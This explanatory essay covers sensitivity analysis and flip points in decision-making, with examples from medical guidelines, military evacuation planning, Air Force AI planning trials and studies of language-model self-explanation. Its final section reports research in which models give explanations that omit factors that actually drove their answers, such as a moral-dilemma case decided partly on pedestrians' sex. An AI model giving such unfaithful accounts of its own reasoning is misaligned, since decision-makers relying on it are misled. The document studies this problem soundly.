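Another solution is to divide each change by the amount that the quantity normally varies. Mayne and colleagues include two versions of this, which they credit to Wachter's paper, among their four measures of distance. Normal variation is easy to calculate from a data set of house prices, but no staff has a data set of comparable evacuations, so it has to judge how wrong each estimate could be. If the airfield's 0.8 rests on this morning's imagery and could be out by 0.05, its flip point is 2.2 times that error away. If the road's 0.7 rests on a week-old report and could be out by 0.2, its flip point is only 0.8 times that error away. The road estimate is therefore the one to check, even though it has to move further to change the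 recommendation.

The right scale for deciding which assumptions to check is how wrong each one could plausibly be. A minister deciding where to send troops would want to measure distance by the effort needed to change the facts, and one worried about the enemy would want to know which changes the enemy could make most easily. I see no reason to expect the nearest change that would reverse the recommendation to be the same in all three cases.

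### Threshold analysis of medical guidelines

Writers of medical guidelines routinely recommend one treatment over dozens of others on evidence that may be biased. They often rely on a network meta-analysis, which pools trials that each compared only a few of the treatments. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) examines how large a bias in each comparison would have to be to change the decision, and what the new decision would be.

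An earlier method changed the data step by step until the recommendation changed. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, replaced this with algebra. The threshold for a piece of evidence is the recommended treatment's lead over a rival divided by the evidence's influence on that lead. This has the same form as the formula for weights. The program repeats the division for every rival and keeps the nearest threshold in each direction.

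Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, applied the method to guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. One guideline covered 41 treatments for social anxiety, with 100 studies and direct evidence on 84 comparisons. The most effective treatment was group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine. The smallest change that would displace it was 0.46 standard deviations in a single comparison, which would put the runner-up, individual cognitive therapy, first. Only five comparisons had thresholds below 0.8, so reviewers could concentrate on those.

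The cut-off of 0.8 is open to question because it comes from a convention about what counts as a large treatment effect, not a large error in estimating one. Phillippo and colleagues accept that someone still has to judge which changes are plausible, and that this is not trivial.

Their other example concerns preventing migraine. The rule was to recommend every treatment that prevented at least half a headache day a month more than placebo and came within half a day of the best treatment. Three drugs qualified. A change of only 0.09 days, or about two hours a month, would have added a fourth. But the change would have to increase that drug's estimated benefit over placebo, and correcting for bias would probably reduce it, because bias in trials usually exaggerates a drug's benefit. Random error could still produce the change. A staff can consider direction in the same way: if the officer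 who estimated the airfield's chances tends to be optimistic, a flip point below 0.8 deserves more attention than one above it.

The migraine example also showed no relation between the quality rating of a piece of evidence and its threshold. Poor evidence may have no influence on the decision, while a small error in good evidence may reverse it. A staff that checks its least reliable reports first could therefore spend its time on reports that have no effect on the recommendation.

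The method can also handle estimates that move together. In a comparison of six clot-dissolving treatments, Phillippo and colleagues examined a trial that supplied two of the estimates. A flaw in that trial, such as failing to blind the patients, could bias both. For treatment 5 to become the best, one of those estimates would have to change by 5.28 on its own, which is implausibly large on the scale they use. If both changed, 0.02 in that estimate and 0.14 in the other would be enough. The 0.14 change alone would already replace the original winner, but with treatment 4. The joint change therefore affects which rival takes over, and a minister who is told only that "the airlift would lose" would not learn which option would replace it.

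### Working backwards from the plan the user wanted

Threshold analysis varies an assumption to find which option would replace the recommended one. A minister who asks "why not the convoy?" has already named the option and wants to know the smallest change that would rank it first. For weighted scores, Mareschal and Wolters (1995) calculated the smallest change in the weights needed to rank any chosen option first.

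Planners need a more general version called inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation takes the costs as given and looks for the best plan. Inverse optimisation takes the wanted plan as given and looks for the costs, as close as possible to the original ones, that would make it the best. If *c* stands for the original costs, *c′* for the changed ones and B for the wanted plan, the task is to

minimise distance(*c*, *c′*) so that cost(B, *c′*) ≤ cost(X, *c′*) for every possible plan X

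The condition covers every plan because a change that helps B may help some third plan even more. In the evacuation, a shorter drive, a longer flight or some of each would have to make up the four-hour difference between the escorted convoy and the airlift.

Martim Brandão, Amanda Coles and Daniele Magazzeni applied this to path planning in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (2021). Their program works on navigation meshes, the maps of passable areas that video games and robots use. The user supplies the path they expected, and the program finds changes to the map that would make that path the best. The program was up to a thousand times faster than general-purpose search methods.

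A flip condition can also be a setting of the planner, such as its time limit. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues gave a planner ten seconds to find a robot's path to a shelf, then simulated a user who had expected the robot to pass the table on the left. They reran the planner until it found such a path, and the resulting explanation was that the planner would have found it with a time limit of 30 seconds. If the minister's convoy lost because the planner ran out of time, the staff should let the program run longer, and no fact about the road would need to change.

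### Searching many assumptions at once

Small errors in the evacuation's six numbers can together reverse the choice, even though no single number could do so without changing by more than 13 per cent. Suppose every non-zero number is wrong by 4 per cent in the direction that hurts the airlift. The airfield's chances are then 0.768 and a successful airlift scores 96, while the road's chances are 0.728 and the convoy scores 93.6 or 20.8. The airlift's expected score is then 73.7, slightly below the convoy's 73.8.

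Five errors would rarely all point the same way if they were independent, but they easily could if one officer who favoured the airlift had supplied every figure.

With two assumptions, an analyst can draw the line on which the options tie. Phillippo and colleagues note that such boundaries are impossible to visualise with more than two or three assumptions, and suggest concentrating on a few pieces of evidence. *Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models* (Butler and colleagues, 1997) instead uses simulation to vary all the weights at once and analyses the results statistically.

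Scenario discovery looks for a short description of the cases in which a plan does badly. It is part of robust decision making, an approach that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation for problems in which people cannot agree on the probabilities. The analyst runs a plan under many combinations of assumptions and marks the failures. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a set of limits on a few assumptions, that contains many failures and little else. Density is the share of cases in the box that are failures, and coverage is the share of all failures that are in the box.

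If the airlift's *p* ranges evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 and its *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, the convoy scores higher in about 31 per cent of cases.

| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 0.75 and *q* above 0.7 | 91% | 73% |
| *p* below 0.7 and *q* above 0.7 | Over 99% | 53% |

The first box gives the minister a simple rule that the airlift is probably the wrong choice if the airfield is worse than 0.75 and the road is better than 0.7. This box misses about a quarter of the failures, and the smaller box misses almost half. Both describe combinations that a list of single flip points would leave out, though neither is a minimal flip condition. The percentages depend on the ranges chosen and are not forecasts, so the 31 per cent is not the probability that the airlift is the wrong choice.

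Benjamin Bryant and Lempert set out the method in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), using a proposed American renewable energy requirement as their example. The requirement was unusually expensive mostly when biomass was scarce and fuel made from it remained costly. Policymakers can watch for those conditions without first agreeing on how likely they are.

### Near ties

When two options score almost the same, a small change in nearly any assumption can reverse the recommendation. In the study of clot-dissolving treatments, changing one trial's result by 0.01 was enough to put a different treatment first. Phillippo and colleagues conclude that, leaving aside cost and side effects, a likely decision would be to recommend any of the top three. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* found that small changes in the evidence would also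 have put another programme first for preventing poisoning among young children, so none stood out as the best. The recommendation for preventing falls, however, was robust.

A misprint can change the ranking when options are nearly tied. In the weighted example from Triantaphyllou and colleagues, the third option comes last with a total of 20.00, but its printed scores of 30, 10, 30 and 10 give 22.00, which ties it with the winner. The published total matches the scores only if both tens are fives, as they are in a later table in the same article.

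Analysts can also mistake a near tie for a failure to find the right answer. Kaczorowski, Donath and colleagues (2026), in *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain*, report that random error in one study could change which treatment ranks first for disability, and that random error in two studies could do so for pain. They still describe their findings as robust, which is fair for the general finding that combined treatments help, but less so for the claim that any particular combination is best.

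A flip point shows where the ranking changes, but not how much the change matters. By the staff's own scoring, a mistake near the flip point makes little difference. If the airfield's chances were really 0.65, the airlift would score only four expected points below the better option, compared with 39 points if they were 0.3.

The choice may matter to the minister even when the expected scores are equal. At *p* = 0.69 both options have an expected score of 69, but the airlift has a 31 per cent chance of scoring nothing, while the convoy has a 30 per cent chance of scoring 20. A minister who fears complete failure more than the scores allow for would have switched to the convoy before the airfield's chances fell that far.

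## Assumptions in military plans and what current AI systems report about them

A staff can calculate flip points only for assumptions it has written down. Military doctrine requires planners to write down some assumptions, and a method from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, helps them find others. AI systems now draft courses of action much faster than a staff, but published accounts of these systems contain little about assumptions.

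### What counts as a planning assumption

Planners make assumptions to fill gaps in what they know, such as how other parties will react when their forces arrive. Under NATO guidance, an assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. It must also not assume away a critical problem, for instance by ignoring what the adversary is capable of. It can be hard to tell when a necessary assumption does this. Planners can't plan an airlift without assuming that the airfield will stay usable, but if the main threat to the airfield is enemy artillery, that assumption comes close to ignoring the artillery.

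The staff then treats each assumption as a possible source of risk and checks it against the risks already on its list. If an assumption turns out false, the staff needs a branch, an alternative version of the plan for the changed circumstances.

In this procedure, an assumption is a statement that either holds or fails. "The airfield will stay usable" therefore leaves out the staff's probability of 0.8, which would go into the risk assessment. A minister might then find the airfield listed as an assumption and its one-in-five chance of closing listed as a risk, but not learn that the convoy would become the preferred option if the probability of the airfield staying usable fell to 0.69.

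American joint doctrine separates assumptions from facts. The version quoted in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) defines a fact as a statement known to be true, such as the verified location of enemy forces, and an assumption as a supposition. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) deliberately ignore this distinction in *Assumption-Based Planning*. They count any assertion about the future that underlies a plan as an assumption, however certain it seems. They treat even "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, because the number came from indirect measurement. Their definition is safer for the evacuation, because a staff that lists "the road is open" as a fact on the basis of a week-old report is unlikely to check it again.

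Civilian leaders can see assumptions before the final briefing if the procedure allows it. The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, a commercial guide to older American doctrine, lists planning assumptions as a usual topic when civilian and military leaders review a plan in progress. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, since replaced, added requirements to offer several feasible options and identify the risks for decision-makers. In a review during planning, the minister could have mentioned the neighbouring government's promise about the road while the staff still had time to use it.

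### Comparing options in a decision matrix

A decision matrix is a table that compares the options using weights. The recommendation can reverse depending on whether the commander chooses to rate the options with words, ranks or numbers.

Suppose the staff compares the three evacuation options only on speed and worst case, using travel times from the planning model and worst-case scores from the original table. A rank of 1 is best. Ratings on each criterion run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, with the remaining option placed proportionally between them.

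| Course of action | Speed (weight 0.6) | Worst case (weight 0.4) | Total from ranks (lowest wins) | Total from ratings (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlift | 4 hours: rank 1, rating 1 | 0 points: rank 3, rating 0 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| Convoy with escort | 8 hours: rank 2, rating 0.85 | 20 points: rank 2, rating 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Sealift | 30 hours: rank 3, rating 0 | 50 points: rank 1, rating 1 | 2.2 | 0.40 |

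With the same facts and weights, the airlift comes first when the options are ranked, but the convoy comes first when they are rated. The convoy is nearly as fast as the airlift and far faster than the sealift, but ranks treat the two gaps as equal. Ratings also have a weakness, because they assume that every hour saved is worth the same. A matrix filled in with "good" and "bad" also hides the size of the gaps, so the staff cannot use it to calculate a flip point.

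NATO's instructions for this stage do not include a sensitivity check, in which the staff would change a weight or score in the matrix to see whether the options stay in the same order. The closest instruction is to rate each option against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy plan, which varies one important assumption between two values. NATO also expects the commander to explain the reasons for the decision, including the risks accepted, but a commander could do that sincerely without knowing that the result depended on using ranks.

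### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when forecasts based on existing trends had become unreliable. Planners apply it to a plan that already exists. It has five steps:

1. Identify the plan's assumptions, and pick out those that are load-bearing, meaning that their failure would force a significant change in the plan.
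2. Find out which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true (or to break it, if that would be welcome).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

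The last three steps all depend on the first two but can come in any order.

An assumption can concern something important without being load-bearing. The Army's draft concept for future warfare assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. Dewar and colleagues did not count this assumption as load-bearing, because the Army would have operated the same way without allies. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the concept would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

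That assumption was also implicit. The team found 23 assumptions behind the concept, 15 stated in the documents and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues later reviewed a sample of the 23 and concluded that only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. This is one case, and the team judged its own list, but it suggests that a staff that tests only its written assumptions may miss the ones its plan depends on.

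To find unwritten assumptions, planners look at the choices in the plan and ask what would have to be true for each one to make sense. They also look for failures that the plan never discusses. Some assumptions are left out because nobody noticed them, and others because they are politically awkward. The Army's concept rested on the assumption that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, which Dewar and colleagues classify as suppressed.

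For the second step, the RAND team asked 16 military officers and analysts to imagine that they had just woken after sleeping for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the present before saying what the Army should do. Their questions showed which changes they thought both possible and important. The team used the exercise to collect possible events rather than to predict what would happen. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. This assumption failed because the threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues remark would not have looked like the most plausible way for it to fail.

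A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. One United Nations intervention in a conflict would not show that the UN was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and even several might leave doubt. Enemies can also send false signals. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar uses a dinner date to illustrate the difference between shaping and hedging. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging.

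For the airlift, the method might produce the following.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airfield stays usable | Enemy artillery moves within range | Send troops to protect the airfield | Keep buses and fuel ready for a convoy |
| Citizens can reach the assembly point | Roadblocks appear inside the city | Negotiate safe passage | Prepare a second assembly point |
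| A neighbouring country lets the aircraft fly over | Its officials stop confirming flight permits | Obtain written permission | Plan a longer route over the sea |

Flip points can make signposts more precise. If the staff knows that the convoy becomes the better choice once the airfield's chances fall below 0.69, it can work out how much enemy artillery would lower them that far.

The evidence that the method works comes mainly from its developers. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for instance, he pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued rapid economic growth. The head of planning agreed that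 the company should consider a downturn, but the market fell before it had finished doing so. This evidence includes no comparison with planners who used another method or simply spent the same time rereading their plans.

### The intelligence analyst's version

Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called a key assumptions check. They write down their current judgement and list the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They then ask why they believe each premise, what could undermine it and whether it was truer in the past than it is now. The premises they still consider essential are the key assumptions.

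The exercise resembles the first two steps of Assumption-Based Planning, but it tests a judgement about the world instead of a plan. It leads to a more carefully qualified assessment or a search for more information, whereas Assumption-Based Planning goes on to consider what the organisation should do. In the evacuation, the intelligence officers would apply it to the figure of 0.8. They might discover that the figure depends on the belief that the enemy has enough artillery for only one target. They should pass this belief to the planners along with the number, because it also determines how the airfield's chances and the road's chances are correlated.

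### What a calculation leaves out

A program that searches for flip conditions can vary only what its model contains. The evacuation model doesn't include the neighbouring country's airspace, so permission to fly there in effect has a probability of 1.

Let *r* be the true probability of permission, and suppose that it is independent of the state of the airfield and that the airlift scores 0 without it. The airlift's expected score is then

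100 × 0.8 × *r* = 80*r*

The convoy still scores 69, so the two tie at *r* = 0.8625, and a chance of refusal of about 14 per cent is enough to reverse the recommendation. A risk of that size lowers the airlift's score exactly as a fall in *p* from 0.8 to 0.69 would, so a staff that had defined *p* as "the airlift can operate" might have allowed for it. But the staff defined *p* as "the airfield stays usable", so an officer checking that will study pictures of the runway and not think to telephone the neighbouring government.

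An assumption shared by every option is even harder to find this way. Suppose the citizens reach the assembly point with probability *s*, and every option scores 0 if they don't. The expected scores are then 80*s* for the airlift, 69*s* for the convoy and 50*s* for the sealift, so the airlift stays ahead at any *s* above zero. Even if someone adds *s* to the model, a search for flip conditions won't identify it as something that would reverse the choice, although the whole evacuation depends on it.

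Assumption-Based Planning has the opposite weakness because it starts from the chosen plan. A team examining the airlift could easily overlook the 0.7 assigned to the road, because that figure is part of the rejected convoy plan. If it rose to 0.857, the convoy would become the better choice even if nothing had gone wrong at the airfield. A staff therefore needs both a calculation that compares the options and people who look for what the calculation omits.

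People outside the planning team can help with the second task. Dewar recommends showing them the list of assumptions and telling them that these are all the planners could think of, which invites them to add any that seem obvious. He also points out that solving one problem can introduce new assumptions. For example, if the staff responds to the threat of shelling by flying at night, the plan depends on the runway lights.

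### The US Air Force's experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which compared military personnel with AI planning tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second, DASH-2, staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes. AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, like failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather.

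The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as the humans after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be right if the human plans had faults too. Henley adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. These figures may come from different tools, but if only 70 per cent of 6,000 plans were valid, somebody would have to find the 1,800 faulty ones.

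The task in DASH-2 was to choose the best available weapon for each target, so its "courses of action" were much narrower than NATO's. About 300 solutions to one such problem are also unlikely to differ enough from one another to meet NATO's exclusivity test.

DASH-3 used harder problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting naval vessel. Henley reports in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' options. The humans took about 19 minutes and the AI systems took less than one.

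These figures compare the best of several tools with the human participants as a whole. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The result is still impressive, and since it is more than a year old, newer tools may well do better.

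Part of the winning tool's success came from preparation. Humans and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, and the company behind the tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. This was sensible, but someone had to decide how to represent the commander's written intent in that form. Those decisions are assumptions too, and a commander who saw only the finished plans would not know about them.

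The published accounts of DASH-2 and DASH-3 report no measurement of explanation. For DASH-2, the Air Force measured the speed, quantity and quality of the solutions, and researchers collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. For DASH-3, the reported results are times and the share of viable options. Trust appears only in participants' remarks. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. This kind of trust in a useful first draft could grow without anyone knowing why the tool preferred one draft to another.

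Even if 97 out of 100 plans are workable, a commander must still choose one, and the choice may depend on a number that is slightly wrong. The DASH-3 briefing documents included the probabilities that particular weapons would defeat particular targets, so a tool could in principle have calculated how far each probability would have to fall before another plan became better. The accounts do not mention any tool doing this.

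The DASH-3 organisers introduced weather effects, including airfield closures, by hand because of limits in the simulation. To the extent that closures came from outside the simulation, a calculation that varied its settings could not have revealed that a plan depended on the airfield staying open.

### Programmes and published designs

Other American projects also promise speed. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a programme led by the company Scale AI to bring AI into planning at major military headquarters. The announcement described rapid generation of several courses of action and AI-supported wargames, which implies that options would be compared, but it did not promise to show what would reverse a choice. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a targeting tool built on software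 agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves, and reports continuing concerns about how to govern them. If options arrive within seconds, commanders will have to choose without knowing the assumptions behind them unless they receive those assumptions just as quickly.

Researchers' published designs give more detail. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a working program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Park and colleagues' South Korean design is an architecture that nobody has yet tested as a whole. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) offers a concept for the Brazilian armed forces.

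| Design | Assumptions | Comparisons | Flip conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | Built into the program, not listed with the results | Yes, between groups of similar plans | None, though it finds how many platoons are needed to win |
| South Korean | Would mark estimated enemy positions on the map | Planned, on success, damage and reliability | None described |
| Brazilian | Planned for procurement and budget studies | Planned, with the advantages and risks of each option | Sensitivity analysis planned for procurement and budget studies only |

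The Swedish program works out where a defending force should place its platoons to stop an enemy advancing through an area near Norrtälje. Sixteen platoons and 14 possible locations allow about two billion billion arrangements. The program simulates 256 of them, then keeps altering and combining the better ones. It groups similar plans and shows the commander the best of each group, so that the list isn't full of near copies. With seven platoons it found 51 groups, and only two contained a winning plan.

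Seven is also the smallest force with which the program could stop the enemy. At that size the predicted outcome changes from defeat to victory, which resembles a flip point, but a commander would need another calculation to learn when a different arrangement would become the best one. Schubert and colleagues mention sensitivity analysis, by which they mean checking whether a slight change to the plan greatly alters its result. This check is useful, but it does not vary the assumptions about the enemy.

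Those assumptions are strong. The enemy platoons follow routes recorded in a 2003 demonstration and keep to them however the battle goes. The best plan for seven platoons puts five of them in one location, where a real enemy might not go. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather. An analyst could enter other routes and run the program again, but would first have to realise that the routes were fixed.

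The program's scoring rule contains a value judgement as well. It looks for the plan with the lowest value of

enemy strength that breaks through + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

Destroying one more unit of enemy strength that would otherwise break through improves the score by 1.1, because it lowers the first term by 1 and raises enemy losses by 1. Each unit of own losses worsens the score by only 0.2. A plan that stops one more unit of enemy strength therefore scores better as long as it adds fewer than 5.5 units of own losses (1.1 divided by 0.2). A commander might agree with that trade-off in a desperate defence but find it appalling in other circumstances. The displays that Schubert and colleagues describe show the platoons' positions and the plans' scores, but not this trade-off.

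Park and colleagues propose a map that would draw observed enemy units with solid lines, and units whose positions the AI has inferred from doctrine and terrain with dashed lines. The other two designs lack this simple feature, which would let a commander see at once which positions are assumptions. The lines would not show which inferred units affect the choice between options, but a program could test this by deleting each one in turn and comparing the options again.

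The Brazilian proposal requires every recommendation to come with a justification that can be traced back to the data sources. Braga and colleagues would test a prototype partly by the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence. This would help a staff catch an outdated report, but a complete chain does not make the explanation faithful. And if nobody has written down that the aircraft need a neighbour's permission, the chain can be complete without it because there is no source to cite.

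## Whether a language model can state what would change its own recommendation

Suppose a language model reads a written briefing on the evacuation and recommends the airlift. The minister asks what would have made it recommend the convoy, and it replies that the airfield's chances would have had to be below 0.69. A program that compares expected scores would get the same figure by varying *p* in the calculation that produced its recommendation. A language model has no entry for *p* that anyone could vary, so its reply is a prediction of what it would write after reading a different briefing.

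The prediction can be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. If the model chose the airlift mainly for the airlift's speed, it might still recommend the airlift at 0.6. The flip point given to the minister would then belong to a rule that the model did not follow.

### Why the test needs a new conversation

To test the reply, someone can lower the airfield's chances in the briefing to just under 0.69, give the edited briefing to the same model in a new conversation and see what it recommends. The conversation has to be new because the text of the old one can affect the result.

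Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested whether seven open models could state what would change their own answers. In one task, a model solved a school mathematics problem and then had to rewrite it so that its own answer would be a specified different number. One model had correctly answered 16 and was given 25 as its target. It changed a quantity from two pounds to three, which made the correct answer 22. When given the new problem in a fresh conversation, it answered 26.

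Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, reached the target number in 86 per cent of its rewritten problems when it could still see the earlier exchange, and in none when it could not. The exchange contained the target, so the model could repeat it. Seeing the earlier exchange can also lower the success rate. On sentences from film reviews, a DeepSeek model succeeded 92 per cent of the time in a fresh conversation but 54 per cent with the earlier exchange in view. A minister who asks "so would you now recommend the convoy?" in the same conversation will therefore learn little from the reply.

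### Changes that overshoot and changes that fall short

Rerunning the model with a stated change shows whether the change is valid. To check whether it is also minimal, researchers need to know exactly where the model's answers change, but most situations have too many variations to test. Mayne and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 by building three small datasets that contain every possible case.

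| Question for the model | Features that vary | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000 a year? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Did this house cost over $1.5 million? | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, answered the question for every case, so the researchers knew each model's full set of answers. For each case, they then asked the model to revise the details so that it would have given the opposite answer, and tested the revision in a new conversation. They did this once with no other conditions and once with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work.

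| Result | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid changes on the income question, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| Valid changes, o3 | 100% on all three questions | About 40% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid changes (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Exact smallest change found, average of all models and questions | 2.9% | 14.9% |

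An excess distance of 1 is the full distance between the two most different cases in a dataset, so o3 overshot by half that distance on the heart disease question. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one costing over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. The equivalent for the minister would be a true but unhelpful statement such as "I would recommend the convoy if the airfield were certain to close and the road were certain to stay open".

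When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models erred in the opposite direction, and most of their changes were too small to alter the answer. The few that worked were close to minimal, mainly because those cases were already near the point where the answer would switch. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32 per cent of the time on any question. The pattern persisted with other measures of distance, 20 versions of each prompt and a setting that makes output more random, although the researchers ran most of these checks on only one model.

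They then tested three possible causes. One was that a model's answers varied from run to run, which would leave it no fixed boundary to find. To check this, they put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings. Its answers varied only close to the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of the changes that had originally failed also failed under all 50.

The weaker models may also have failed in some cases because they could not tell which of two changes was smaller. This does not explain o3's failures, because o3 made no mistakes when it had to pick the closest of four cases. On that test, the models trained to reason at length before answering were right 98 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 72 per cent for the others.

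The remaining explanation was that the models do not predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of written reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B. The reasoning compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but never addressed whether the model would give a different answer, and it often treated the question as if it were about some other model. The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan that required it to predict its own answers. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and the predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. That is a plausible cause, but 30 samples from one model cannot establish it or show whether the limitation is fundamental.

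### Explanations that help others predict the model

A model that cannot locate its boundary may still be able to give useful information about how it decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

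(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in an observer's predictive accuracy that is achieved with the explanations. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations reduced accuracy.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving a company and moral dilemmas. The cases in most pairs differed in one or two features. The observers were five other language models. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

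To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. The researchers emphasise this advantage, which is real, but the replacements still provided about 90 per cent of the benefit, so observers could have learned most of the same information from another model's explanations.

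Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, as the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. Its explanation had not mentioned the pedestrians' sex, even though this had affected the decision.

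Average results also hide large differences between topics. The gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. An evacuation involves both forecasts and judgements about which losses are worse, so the diabetes figure may overstate the gain to expect there. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

It is also unclear whether people benefit as much as other models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent when they could read its explanations, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail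 in the explanation.

The two-point improvement is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, so it could easily be chance. It also varied with the type of question, with accuracy rising six points on questions that included extra background facts and falling two on questions written by GPT-3.5. When language models made the predictions instead of people, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Both gains are far larger than the human one, so an explanation that helps a language model may not help a minister.

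### Why the results point in different directions

The 2025 and 2026 results can both be right because the experiments test different things. Suppose a model explains that it chose the airlift mainly because the airfield would probably stay usable. An observer could correctly infer that the model would choose the convoy if the probability of the airfield staying usable were 0.1. The explanation would score well on that case without showing whether the model would switch at 0.69 or 0.5. A minister who wants to know what would reverse the recommendation needs that number, so the 2025 test is closer to the minister's question and its poor results matter more.

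The 2026 experiment also used newer models, which may account for some of the difference. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model had to edit a film review, or a pair of sentences, just enough to change its own classification. Each doubling in model size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points.

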